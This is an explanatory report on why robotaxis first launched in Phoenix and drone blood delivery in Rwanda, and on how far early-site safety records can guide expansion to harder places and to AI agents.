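# Where Risky Autonomous Technologies Are First Deployed and Why It Matters for Safety

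## What is a first deployment, and why might the place matter?

A first deployment is the first use of a technology to serve the public or paying customers, rather than in a closed test. Technologies that act with little human supervision have tended to be first deployed in only a few places. Robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) started in Phoenix, Arizona, delivery drones in Rwanda, and AI software that prescribes medicines in Utah. These are early sites, meaning places, organisations or groups of users where a technology is in use before it spreads. People elsewhere then have to decide how far to trust the results from these sites.

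Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows why that can be difficult. Through December 2025 it counted 170.7 million miles with no human driver, about 94 percent of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow is rare and much of the year is dry. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, and ended up in a creek, and in May another got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, Georgia. By then, Claims Journal (2026) reported, the company had stopped service in both cities. Waymo's published mileage by city does not list San Antonio, even in the figures through June 2026, and Atlanta makes up about 3 percent of the total.

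The contrast between early sites and newer cities is less sharp than it sounds, because early sites flood too. According to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026), heavy rain led Waymo to halt its Bay Area service in November. Still, Waymo's cars handled flooding badly in newer cities even after the fleet had driven well over a hundred million miles.

### Tests, pilots and services

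A closed test keeps the public out. Governing's *Making Way for Robotaxis* (2026) describes one such test site, the University of Michigan's Mcity, which has 32 acres and its own intersections. Researchers there can test driverless cars in situations that would be dangerous on a real street. A supervised pilot lets the public in on limited terms, usually with someone watching who can intervene. A full commercial service is a business open to ordinary paying customers.

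California makes these distinctions in its regulations. Since 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, has run pilot programmes that let companies carry passengers in test vehicles free of charge, as CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains. In November 2020 it added "deployment" programmes, under which companies may charge fares. Both the pilot and deployment programmes have versions with and without a safety driver, so a company can charge fares while a human still sits at the wheel. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the vehicle permits, defines deployment more broadly. In its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, deployment covers use by members of the public who do not work for the manufacturer, selling or leasing the vehicles, and carrying people or goods for a fee, when these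 happen outside a testing programme.

A pilot that serves real customers is a first deployment in the ordinary sense, even where the rules class it as testing. But it provides weaker evidence than a full service. If a safety driver takes over whenever the car hesitates, the crash record reflects the car and the driver together, so it doesn't show how the car would perform alone.

### What picks the place

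People usually attribute a technology's starting place to rules, demand or infrastructure. Rules are the easiest to see. A jurisdiction is a territory, such as a country, state or city, with its own power to permit or forbid a use, and some require much less than others. Steve Zylstra, who heads the Arizona Technology Council, told Governing that his state has "a very, very light regulatory regime" and called it the antithesis of California.

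Demand is the need for the service. The first large market for mobile money, which lets people send and store money by phone without a bank account, was Kenya, where many people worked in the cities and supported relatives in villages far from any bank branch. Infrastructure means the surrounding conditions the technology needs, which for a car include the weather. Snow can hide lane lines and the edge of the road. Governing notes that robotaxi companies had kept mostly to warmer climates, and that Waymo didn't begin its first tests in a snowy climate, in Detroit, until November 2025.

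Some of these cases are better guides to autonomous machines than others. In a robotaxi, a delivery drone or an AI prescribing system, a machine does at least part of the job of a driver, a pilot or a doctor, and it can make that person's mistakes or new ones. In a video consultation, a doctor still decides on the treatment, and with mobile money, the customer orders each payment. The history of these two services helps explain how a regulated service comes to be launched in a particular place, but it is little help in judging whether a machine that was safe in one town will be safe in the next.

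### Conditions, exposure and the human benchmark

A safety record applies to a particular set of operating conditions, which are the roads, weather, hours, tasks and users for which a regulator or the company has cleared the system. The vehicle industry calls these conditions the "operational design domain". In 2022, when California first allowed two companies to charge for rides with a safety driver aboard, neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain, according to Mondaq's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits*. For a system that prescribes drugs, the equivalent would be a list of those drugs and a description of the patients who may have them.

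Companies and regulators can narrow operating conditions as well as widen them. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the interim remedy as a change to the "approved scope of operation" to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In November, the California DMV also banned Waymo from freeways after the company's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

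Limits of this kind work only if the operator can tell when the car is about to exceed them. The Atlanta cars got stuck after the interim remedy was in place. Waymo said this happened because the streets had flooded before the official warning went out (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures, such as miles, flights, prescriptions or completed tasks. A count of failures means very little without it. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that autonomous vehicles in the United States drove about 3.3 times as far in 2025 as in 2024, while the incident rate fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The number of incidents therefore nearly doubled. To anyone following the news, the technology would have seemed to be getting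 worse, even though each mile had become less likely to produce an incident (assuming that companies reported the same way in both years).

Even the mileage in that example is partly guesswork. The estimate scales up Waymo's announced milestones using the company's share of all autonomous driving, and the two available figures for that share are 49 and 68 percent. Many comparisons have no mileage estimate at all. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), covers every operator that files crash reports with the federal government. Because some of those operators do not publish their mileage, the study can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

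A failure rate then needs to be compared with a human benchmark, which is the failure rate of people doing the same work under comparable conditions. Making the conditions comparable takes some effort. Waymo, for example, starts with police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road being compared, which excludes freeways. It adjusts the injury figures for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that people never report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

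The resulting benchmark varies widely between cities. Human drivers have 1.95 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates are 0.56 and 0.67. The company can therefore report a 71 percent reduction in Phoenix and a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, although its cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. The difference between those percentages comes mostly from the human crash rates. A headline figure for "all locations" combines such cities in proportions that depend on where the company has chosen to drive.

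### When the early record is a guide

Results from early sites are representative evidence if they predict results at the later sites about which someone is making a decision. For example, when a robotaxi company enters Miami, its insurer has to set a price before the cars have any record there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used data on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. More than 90 percent of the miles were in three of the four, and Jang argues that a new city should not be treated as another draw from the same distribution of risk. The software also changes, so last year's miles may not reflect how the current cars drive.

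California law includes a version of this idea. A company that wants to deploy ordinary driverless cars must first test them for 50,000 miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". A maker of heavy trucks needs 500,000 miles with a driver aboard and another 500,000 without. Up to 400,000 miles of each total may come from other jurisdictions if conditions there are the same as or comparable to those planned for California, so how much outside testing qualifies depends on what counts as comparable.

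Companies choose early sites where they expect to succeed, and whatever made success likely there, such as clear weather or an unusually pressing need, may be missing at later sites. This is site selection bias, the error that arises when a site's chance of going first is linked to how well the technology performs there.

Driving more miles in the same places will not show how often a car would fail elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car mishandles one flooded road in ten. In a dry city it encounters a flooded road once every 10 million miles, so it fails once every 100 million miles. In a wet city it encounters one every 100,000 miles and fails once every million miles. The failure rate is a hundred times higher with identical software. Testing in the wet city might not reveal the problem either. If floods came at random, a 50,000-mile test there would encounter no flooded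 roads about six times in ten.

Comparing the cars with local human drivers corrects for some of this, but only where the same things are hard for people and for machines. Waymo's figures are fairly encouraging here. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only about a fifth higher in San Francisco. The city also suggests that companies don't always start where driving is easy. But Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor its benchmark covers driving in snow. The floods show that a hazard can be nearly absent from a very large record and still matter in the next city.

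There is still a good case for starting where it is easiest, because a new system makes more mistakes, and in an easy setting they are rarer and do less harm. Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport brought in robotaxis this way from 2023. At first people drove the cars while the sensors gathered data, then the computer drove with a person aboard, and finally the cars ran empty. Over the same years they moved from the edge of the airport into the main traffic. They now make more than a thousand pickups and drop-offs a day, and the airport's deputy director for operations told Governing that there had been only a couple of "very minor incidents". That is one official's account of one airport, but starting at the terminal kerb would have had no obvious benefit.

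Deploying first in an easy place becomes a problem when people treat the results as clearance to operate in much harder places. Expanding in small steps reduces that risk, and regulators can require it. Under rules that California adopted in 2026, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather in which its vehicles operate, when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

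### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or making payments, with limited supervision. Agents also have early sites, but because a software company can offer the same agent in many countries at once, the "place" is more often a kind of work or user than a territory, such as a team of programmers or the accounts department of a bank. Those users may be unrepresentative in the way a dry city is. For example, a programmer who can read the code an agent writes will catch errors that a less expert customer would miss.

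Much basic information is still missing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, lists the domains in which agents are used among the questions that have no clear answer yet. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* advises policymakers to gather evidence before writing prescriptive rules, partly through regulatory sandboxes, in which selected firms test a product on real customers for a limited time, under relaxed rules and official supervision. Gathering that evidence will require a measure of exposure, and agents have no obvious equivalent of miles driven. A simple count of tasks would treat a one-minute task that affects nothing of value the same as a day-long task with access to a company's payments.

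## Why did robotaxis start in Phoenix?

In October 2020, Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs to anyone with its app. Passengers in Singapore and Pittsburgh had ridden in self-driving cars four years earlier, but with someone in the front seat ready to take over. Phoenix was the first place where the general public could book a car with nobody at the wheel. Arizona's governor had spent five years encouraging companies to bring self-driving cars to the state, and during that time an Uber test car killed a pedestrian there.

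### The 2015 order

On 25 August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09. The order required the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) and other agencies to "undertake any steps necessary to support" self-driving vehicles on public roads, according to SAFE, an energy security group that welcomed the order.

The law firm Snell & Wilmer counted only four basic requirements in the order. The developer had to choose or authorise whoever operated the car, an operator had to monitor the car and be able to direct it, the operator needed a US driving licence, and the company needed accident insurance. But the order applied these rules to "such pilot programs" and encouraged universities to set up pilots, so it is unclear whether all four covered a company testing on its own.

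The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later examined Arizona's rules. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the order's only requirement for how the automated system operated was that someone inside or outside the car should direct its movement if necessary. The order did not tell ADOT to ask for applications, so a company could start testing without showing the state how it trained its operators or what it would do if the software failed.

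Ducey also created an oversight committee, with members from the transport, public safety and insurance departments, his own office and the University of Arizona. It first met a year after the order. Kevin Biesty, a committee member and ADOT's deputy director for policy, said in Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology* that the committee was looking for ways to advance the technology and remove any regulation that could get in the way. Phoenix New Times' *New Rules* reports that the committee met once or perhaps twice and did little else. In October 2017, when several companies were testing cars on local roads, a police lieutenant in the suburb of Chandler told Phoenix New Times that there was still "no protocol in place" for driverless vehicles.

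### Waymo's choice

In April 2016, Google's self-driving car project, renamed Waymo that December, began testing around Phoenix, its fourth test city after Mountain View in California, Austin in Texas and Kirkland in Washington state. Fortune's *Google Is Expanding Self-Driving Car Testing to This City* (2016) reported that Kirkland had offered wet weather, and that Google said Phoenix would show how its sensors coped with extreme heat and dust. Google also praised Arizona's welcome. It had been arguing with California since December 2015 over proposed rules that would require a steering wheel, brake pedals and a licensed driver in every test car.

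For its first commercial service, Waymo wanted a city that was "semi-challenging, but not impossible", according to Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities*. Difficult conditions help in testing because they expose problems, but a taxi service has to work. After weeks of considering and visiting candidates, Waymo's Chris Ludwick and his colleagues spent eight hours driving around Phoenix in 2016. They took notes on roundabouts, construction zones and road laws, and the company chose the city.

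Ludwick said Waymo chose Phoenix because the company could tackle some of the hardest parts of driving there but "not have to solve everything in order to get to a commercial service". He said the city had many wide boulevards with three lanes in each direction and speed limits of up to 45 mph, so the cars would have to make difficult manoeuvres such as turning left across three lanes of oncoming traffic. But its infrastructure was new, it had fewer pedestrians and cyclists than older American cities, and it had no snow or ice.

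He gave this explanation about six years after the event, when the service was already running, and a company has reasons to make its choices sound well planned. An outside account from 2019 is broadly similar, though. Rob Toews, an investor who had worked on strategy at the rival company Zoox, listed the criteria that companies were using. As Toews, in *How AV companies are picking their U.S. launch markets*, explained, they wanted:

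- a large population;
- a dense but simple street layout, preferably near an airport;
- little rain and no snow;
- permissive state rules;
- a power grid that could charge an electric fleet;
- a market that no competitor had already taken.

Toews attributed Waymo's choice of Phoenix to its population, sunshine and lax regulation. The city was less dense than would be ideal for a taxi business, since cars in denser cities spend less time driving between customers, but density also makes driving harder. Philipp Kampshoff, a McKinsey consultant, told Tech Brew that Manhattan was probably the hardest place in the country for a robotaxi and also one of the most profitable. Waymo seems to have accepted a less profitable market in exchange for easier driving.

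Arizona was trying to attract the industry at the same time. Steve Zylstra of the Arizona Technology Council told Governing that Ducey had invited Waymo to work with the legislature and trade associations on industry-friendly rules. The 2015 order came more than seven months before Google's test cars arrived. Waymo chose Arizona from a list of candidates partly because of these efforts.

Waymo began carrying members of the public in 2017 through a programme for selected "early riders". Smart Cities Dive reported that Arizona gave the company a permit in early 2018 to operate as a transportation network company, the legal category for ride-hailing firms.

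### Uber's move from California

Uber came to Arizona because of a dispute over a permit. On 14 December 2016 it launched self-driving cars in San Francisco, its home city, with people at the wheel to supervise. The same day, the California DMV ordered it to stop until it had a testing permit, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Uber refused, arguing that its cars did not need a permit under the state's rules for autonomous vehicles because human drivers partly operated them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*.

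A week after the launch, California's DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 of Uber's cars. The state allowed companies to test the technology with a permit. Twenty other manufacturers had one, and Uber could have been back on the road within 72 hours of getting its own, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*.

Instead, Uber put the cars on trucks to Arizona the next day. Ducey had been promoting the state to the company on social media, and he said Arizona welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads", VOA reported. ADOT made a similar pitch that day. Its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) said the state was ideal partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required". By early 2018, about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars were in Arizona, Automotive Fleet reported.

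### The 2018 order

Ducey signed a second order, 2018-04, on 1 March 2018. It stated that cars could operate "with, or without, a person present in the vehicle". Waymo was already running some cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, said that only one or two companies had been active on a large scale in 2015 and that many others had since been in touch, according to KJZZ's *Gov. Ducey Sets New Rules Of The Road For Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

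For cars with nobody inside, the company had to send ADOT a written statement confirming three things:

- The vehicle met federal safety standards or had an exemption.
- It could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the automated system failed.
- It met the state's registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

A company had up to 60 days after it started testing to submit the statement, and ADOT could order it to stop if it failed to do so. NTSB found that ADOT had no process for checking whether the statements were accurate. The order also required the state's public safety department to work out how police and other emergency crews should deal with driverless cars. The Arizona Daily Star reported that police could cite the operator for traffic offences even if the operator was the corporation that had built the car.

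If a self-driving car had a person inside, the order required only that the company follow existing laws and ADOT's rules. It had no rules on how to train that person or keep them attentive. Nearly all the self-driving cars in Arizona, including Uber's, had a person inside.

Reporters disagreed about whether the state had become stricter. Phoenix New Times announced the end of the "Wild West" for self-driving cars. Randazzo, in *Gov. Ducey*, wrote that the governor had acted to keep Arizona the most permissive state. Both were partly right. Companies with driverless cars now had to file paperwork, but filing it gave them explicit permission to operate, and the state did not test the cars or review a safety plan first.

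### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Seventeen days after the order, on the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. She was not at a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with one Uber employee behind the wheel.

The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

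The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in. The system did not warn her when that second began. By the time it ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched that off whenever Uber's software was driving.

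The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. AZPM reported that she had been watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB calculated that she had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving that evening looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. It concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been attentive.

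Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had done little to prevent it. The self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

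Uber had not solved the problem even though its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely came across people crossing outside crosswalks. Presumably the operators or the pedestrians had avoided collisions in those encounters. The company's earlier incident record would not have caused much alarm either, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the test car.

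### Arizona's response

The NTSB listed ADOT's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash, along with Uber's safety failings and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had never sent the state an application or a safety statement. The 2015 order didn't require either, and the 2018 order exempted companies that kept a person in each car.

Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash. A week later, Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona, but not that of any other company, including Waymo. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that public safety came first (Fortune, 2018). Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

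In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of the Institute of Automated Mobility, a research body that would also advise on policy. His chief of staff, Adams, said the state had not been wrong to allow testing before it had answers to some of the questions it was now asking, according to the Arizona Daily Star. A year later the NTSB noted that other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. It recommended that the state require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing risks, including inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. Ducey's spokesman said the state would review the recommendations.

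An Arizona bill introduced in 2020 would have required ADOT to write testing standards, but the department's timeline of autonomous vehicle laws does not include it. In 2021 the legislature instead passed a bill that put much of the 2018 order into law. Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813* records votes of 59 to 0 in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate. The law requires companies that run cars without a human driver to submit their own certification and a plan for dealing with the police. It also gives ADOT a formal procedure for suspending a vehicle's registration and bars cities and counties from adding their own requirements, except at airports.

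Pennsylvania, where Uber had also been testing, changed more. It had no guidance for such tests at the time of the crash, but in July 2018 it issued guidance that called for a second person in the front of the car at speeds above 25 mph, or extra training for an operator working alone. State officials told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's methods had significantly influenced them. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did. Uber returned to public roads that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, driving no faster than 25 mph with two people in each car.

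A rule like Pennsylvania's would have applied to a car with one operator on a 45 mph road in Tempe. It is less clear that California's rules would have helped. They required trained operators, prior testing in controlled conditions and crash reports. But by March 2018 Uber was testing in San Francisco again, and the whole division, not just the Tempe operation, had no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well different states' rules worked.

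### What California's rules held back

The rules affected when a commercial service could start more than where companies tested. By January 2019 California had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car, one for testing without an operator, and none for deployment. Waymo held the permit for testing without an operator but had not yet used it. Until November 2020, when California created a programme that allowed robotaxi companies to charge fares, a company that wanted to run a paid driverless service had to do so in another state. Waymo had opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public a month earlier.

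Light regulation made it possible for Waymo to launch in Phoenix, but it doesn't explain why Waymo chose Phoenix over cities in other permissive states. In June 2019, 21 states had no regulations on testing automated vehicles, and Toews considered Florida as permissive as Arizona. The roads, the weather, the size of the market and Ducey's active recruitment are more convincing explanations.

### Other first cities

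In Singapore the government took more of the initiative. It had opened public roads in one-north, a business district, as a test area for self-driving vehicles. In August 2016 nuTonomy, a start-up founded by MIT researchers, began offering free rides there to invited passengers, with an engineer in the car. Singapore therefore started before Phoenix, if a supervised trial counts as a start.

Companies chose San Francisco despite the state's rules. Toews noted that Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Zoox had both committed to the city although its streets were notoriously difficult and regulation was demanding. He thought its status as the capital of the technology industry had played a part. In 2022, San Francisco became Waymo's second city for fully driverless cars. It was close to the company's headquarters and had more pedestrians, denser streets and different weather than Phoenix.

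City governments in China strongly influenced where robotaxis launched. Baidu, the internet company, is based in Beijing, but in August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing gave it permission to charge for rides with no human driver or supervisor in the car. The first permits covered only certain districts and daytime hours. In Abu Dhabi, public authorities, which had made autonomous transport part of the emirate's long-term plans, worked with a foreign company. The Chinese developer WeRide began carrying passengers there in 2021 with a local partner and a safety operator in each car. A commercial service without safety operators, booked through Uber, followed in late 2025.

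Tesla started in Austin, where it has its headquarters and a large factory. In June 2025 it began giving rides there to invited customers, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Texas had also prevented its cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles since 2017. The technology was already familiar to people in Austin because Google had been testing it there ten years earlier.

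A robotaxi company's first city does not necessarily stay its largest market. Governing reported that in early 2026 Waymo had about 2,000 cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, and planned to enter nearly 20 more places. California, which had been too restrictive for the first launch, had become Waymo's biggest market, with more than half of the cars, including about a thousand in the Bay Area. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, nearly twice the fleet reported at the start of the year.

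## Why did drone delivery start in Rwanda?

In October 2016 Zipline, a drone company from California, began flying blood to hospitals in rural Rwanda, with the Rwandan government as its customer. Other companies were also trying drone delivery. The convenience-store chain 7-Eleven made 77 deliveries in Reno, Nevada, that November, and Amazon made its first commercial drone delivery in December, to a farmhouse in England. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Zipline's Ambitious Medical Drone Delivery in Africa* (2017), Zipline was the first company to deliver emergency medical products by drone as a regular service.

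### How the service works

Zipline built its first base on a hilltop near the town of Muhanga. When a hospital orders blood by phone, staff at the base pack it into a small fixed-wing plane, which can carry 1.5 kilograms, and launch the plane from a catapult. The plane follows a pre-programmed route, drops the package by paper parachute into a target area five metres across, and flies back. An operator watches the flight on a tablet and talks to air traffic control in the capital, Kigali, but cannot steer the plane.

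The first hospital, Kabgayi, was five kilometres from the base and close to a good paved road. Zipline chose it partly because trucks could deliver blood quickly if the drones failed. The second, Muhororo, was much harder to reach, and its staff could spend a whole day fetching blood from Kigali. At first, the aviation authority allowed flights only in daylight.

### The reasons for choosing Rwanda

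Most of Rwanda's 478 health centres and many of its 35 district hospitals depended on poorly maintained dirt roads, which were especially hard to use in the two rainy seasons. Blood has to stay cold and lasts only 42 days, so a hospital that stocks plenty of every type will waste some of it. Hospitals could not store platelets or frozen plasma.

These problems explain why Zipline started with blood, but they were not unique to Rwanda. The founders had developed their idea on visits to Tanzania in 2014, where they saw a database of medical emergencies, many in places that treatment could not reach in time. But Tanzania is far larger than Rwanda, which is about the size of Maryland. Zipline's drones had a range of 150 kilometres and could serve nearly half of Rwanda from one base.

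Rwanda also offered a single national buyer, so a company did not have to win over independent hospitals one at a time. The government guaranteed a minimum number of deliveries and paid a fixed price for each, though neither side would disclose the terms.

Having the government as a customer also helped Zipline with the aviation regulator. William Hetzler, one of the company's founders, said in the World Economic Forum's *Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit* (2018) that Zipline did not want to approach an aviation authority as a foreign firm. In Rwanda, the health ministry made the case for the company, and the president's office stayed involved throughout.

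Rwanda's skies were also fairly empty. Zipline argued to the Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority that there was so little air traffic that the risk of a collision was negligible, even if nobody kept its drones apart from other aircraft. That argument would not have worked near a busy American airport.

The Forum helped Rwanda write its later drone rules and has promoted them since, so its account is not neutral. But MIT Technology Review's reporter, who visited in February 2017, also emphasised the roads, the country's size and the cooperative regulator. Need seems to be the least distinctive cause. Rwanda stood out because it was compact and its government was ready to buy and approve the service.

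### The service came before the rule

Zipline and the health ministry began talking in early 2015. Rwanda's first drone regulations, published in May 2016 (Official Gazette, 2016), would have prohibited Zipline's flights if they had applied. A pilot had to keep the drone within 300 metres and in sight with the naked eye, could fly only one drone at a time, and could not fly over towns. (The Forum dates the first regulations to 2015.)

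However, the regulations exempted government aircraft. They also allowed autonomous drones for public functions such as delivering emergency supplies, if officials authorised each flight. This matches Zipline's service so closely that the government may well have had the company in mind. Zipline's drones flew as "state aircraft". On paper, the government body that contracted for such a service was also responsible for overseeing it, including checking that the aircraft were fit to fly.

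According to the Forum, the aviation authority did much of the checking in practice. Zipline spent about six months planning with the health ministry and another year working with the authority. Inspectors visited the site and reviewed how the company trained its staff. In one demonstration, a drone had to stay on its route and at its assigned altitude over a short course. In another, Zipline showed that a drone could circle for an hour and still deliver usable blood. The authority then approved each route and each hospital separately.

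Rwanda adopted a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight in January 2018, 15 months after the service began, so the rule cannot have attracted Zipline to the country. Until then, officials had regulated Zipline under an exemption, although The EastAfrican's *Rwanda skies now open for commercial drone flyers* (2018) described it as "unregulated until recently". The Forum acknowledges that the new rule slowed the company's work for a while. Zipline was planning to expand from 21 delivery sites to 473, and Hetzler said reviewing the routes would take five years.

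### One flight request, step by step

The 2018 rule is performance-based, meaning that it sets the safety level an operation must reach and lets the operator decide how to reach it. Suppose a company wants to fly medicines 40 kilometres from a depot to a clinic, over hills and farmland, with nobody keeping the drone in sight.

According to the Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Operator Certificate*, the company first sends the authority a description of the operation and a risk assessment. On the authority's *UAS CONOPs form*, the company describes the drone's range and backup battery, the wind and icing it can withstand, the expected weather and the crew. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the company also explains how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

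The authority then considers the people, the place, the purpose and the aircraft together. The drone might hit another aircraft, so the company could show that few planes use the area and agree on an altitude with air traffic control. The drone might also fall on someone, so the company could plan a route around villages and fit a parachute. If the authority is not satisfied, it can ask for more, such as extra training, a second pilot or proof that the system is reliable. It then approves or refuses the mission.

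The 2016 regulations would have barred a private company from making this flight, regardless of any evidence about traffic or reliability, because the clinic is more than 300 metres from the pilot.

The United States also limited drones to the operator's line of sight in 2017, unless the operator obtained a special review. By late 2022, companies could make limited flights beyond sight under waivers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to FreightWaves' *Rwanda launches nationwide drone delivery service with Zipline*. An FAA committee had recommended looser rules that March. Both countries therefore examined operations individually, but Rwanda could approve them under its ordinary rules instead of requiring companies to seek an exception.

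Performance-based regulation is demanding for the regulator, whose staff have to judge whether each safety argument is sound. Rwanda may not intend to use it permanently. In a presentation, Andrew Mutabaruka, the authority's head of aviation safety, described it as the approach to use until the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, issues international standards.

### What researchers measured

The drones were faster than road transport. A systematic review, *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, summarises a study by Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) of 12,733 orders that drones delivered between March 2017 and December 2019. Deliveries took 49.6 minutes on average, including packing. This was 79 minutes faster than the blood service's estimated driving times and 98 minutes faster than those from Google Maps. Both road figures were estimates, not timed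 journeys. The average saving ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on distance and road quality.

The same researchers used monthly records from 2015 to 2019 to see whether the amount of expired blood changed after drone deliveries began. About seven fewer units expired each month, a 67 percent reduction after one year. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the drones from other changes at the time.

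*Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, a study by Harriet Jeon, Hummy Song and colleagues, reduces that problem by using the fact that hospitals joined at different times. It compares the changes at hospitals after they joined with the changes over the same period at hospitals that had not yet done so. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care* gives the main results for hospitals with drone delivery:

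- They kept 63 percent less red blood cell stock.
- They wasted 40 percent less blood.
- In-hospital deaths among mothers with severe bleeding after childbirth fell by 51 percent.
- In-hospital deaths among trauma patients fell by 30 percent.

This method assumes that hospitals that joined early and those that joined late would otherwise have followed similar trends. The assumption is worth testing but may not hold, because Zipline did not choose its first hospital at random.

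Deaths fell mainly at hospitals near the drone bases. Those hospitals also gave more transfusions, especially of the platelets and plasma that they could not store. Hospitals farther away reduced waste the most, but their patients' survival improved less. Medical results near a base were therefore a poor guide to results at the edge of its range, even within one small country.

Zipline has described the results more broadly than the study supports. It credits its network with "a 51% reduction in maternal deaths" (Zipline, 2026), but the study's 51 percent figure applies only to deaths in hospital from bleeding after childbirth. Bleeding accounted for about a quarter of Rwanda's maternal deaths, according to MIT Technology Review.

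These results cover health care and supplies, not how often the drones crash. The Forum reported that Zipline, the health ministry and the aviation authority were counting flights and incidents, but it did not publish a rate. Operators must now report accidents and incidents to the authority within 24 hours, and again each quarter. Zipline says it has "safely flown" more than 120 million commercial miles. That total covers four continents, and the company does not define "safely" or say how many crashes there have been.

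### Switzerland and Malawi

Drone delivery can start in a country with good roads, as it did in Switzerland. Matternet, another Californian company, worked with Swiss Post, the national postal service, to carry medical items between hospitals and laboratories. Its first Swiss flights, in 2015, were over a field, and the aviation office would not let the drones fly even over cows. By the end of 2018, the drones had made about 2,000 flights over the city of Lugano.

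The Swiss regulator took an approach similar to Rwanda's. Its officials told the Forum that they could not refuse a flight just because they had no procedure for judging its safety. They developed a risk assessment method that grew into the international specific operations risk assessment, which Rwanda also used. But the office lacked the resources for this work, and in October 2017 it stopped all approvals. Officials said that flights approved with the new method had led to some incidents but no "intolerable outcomes".

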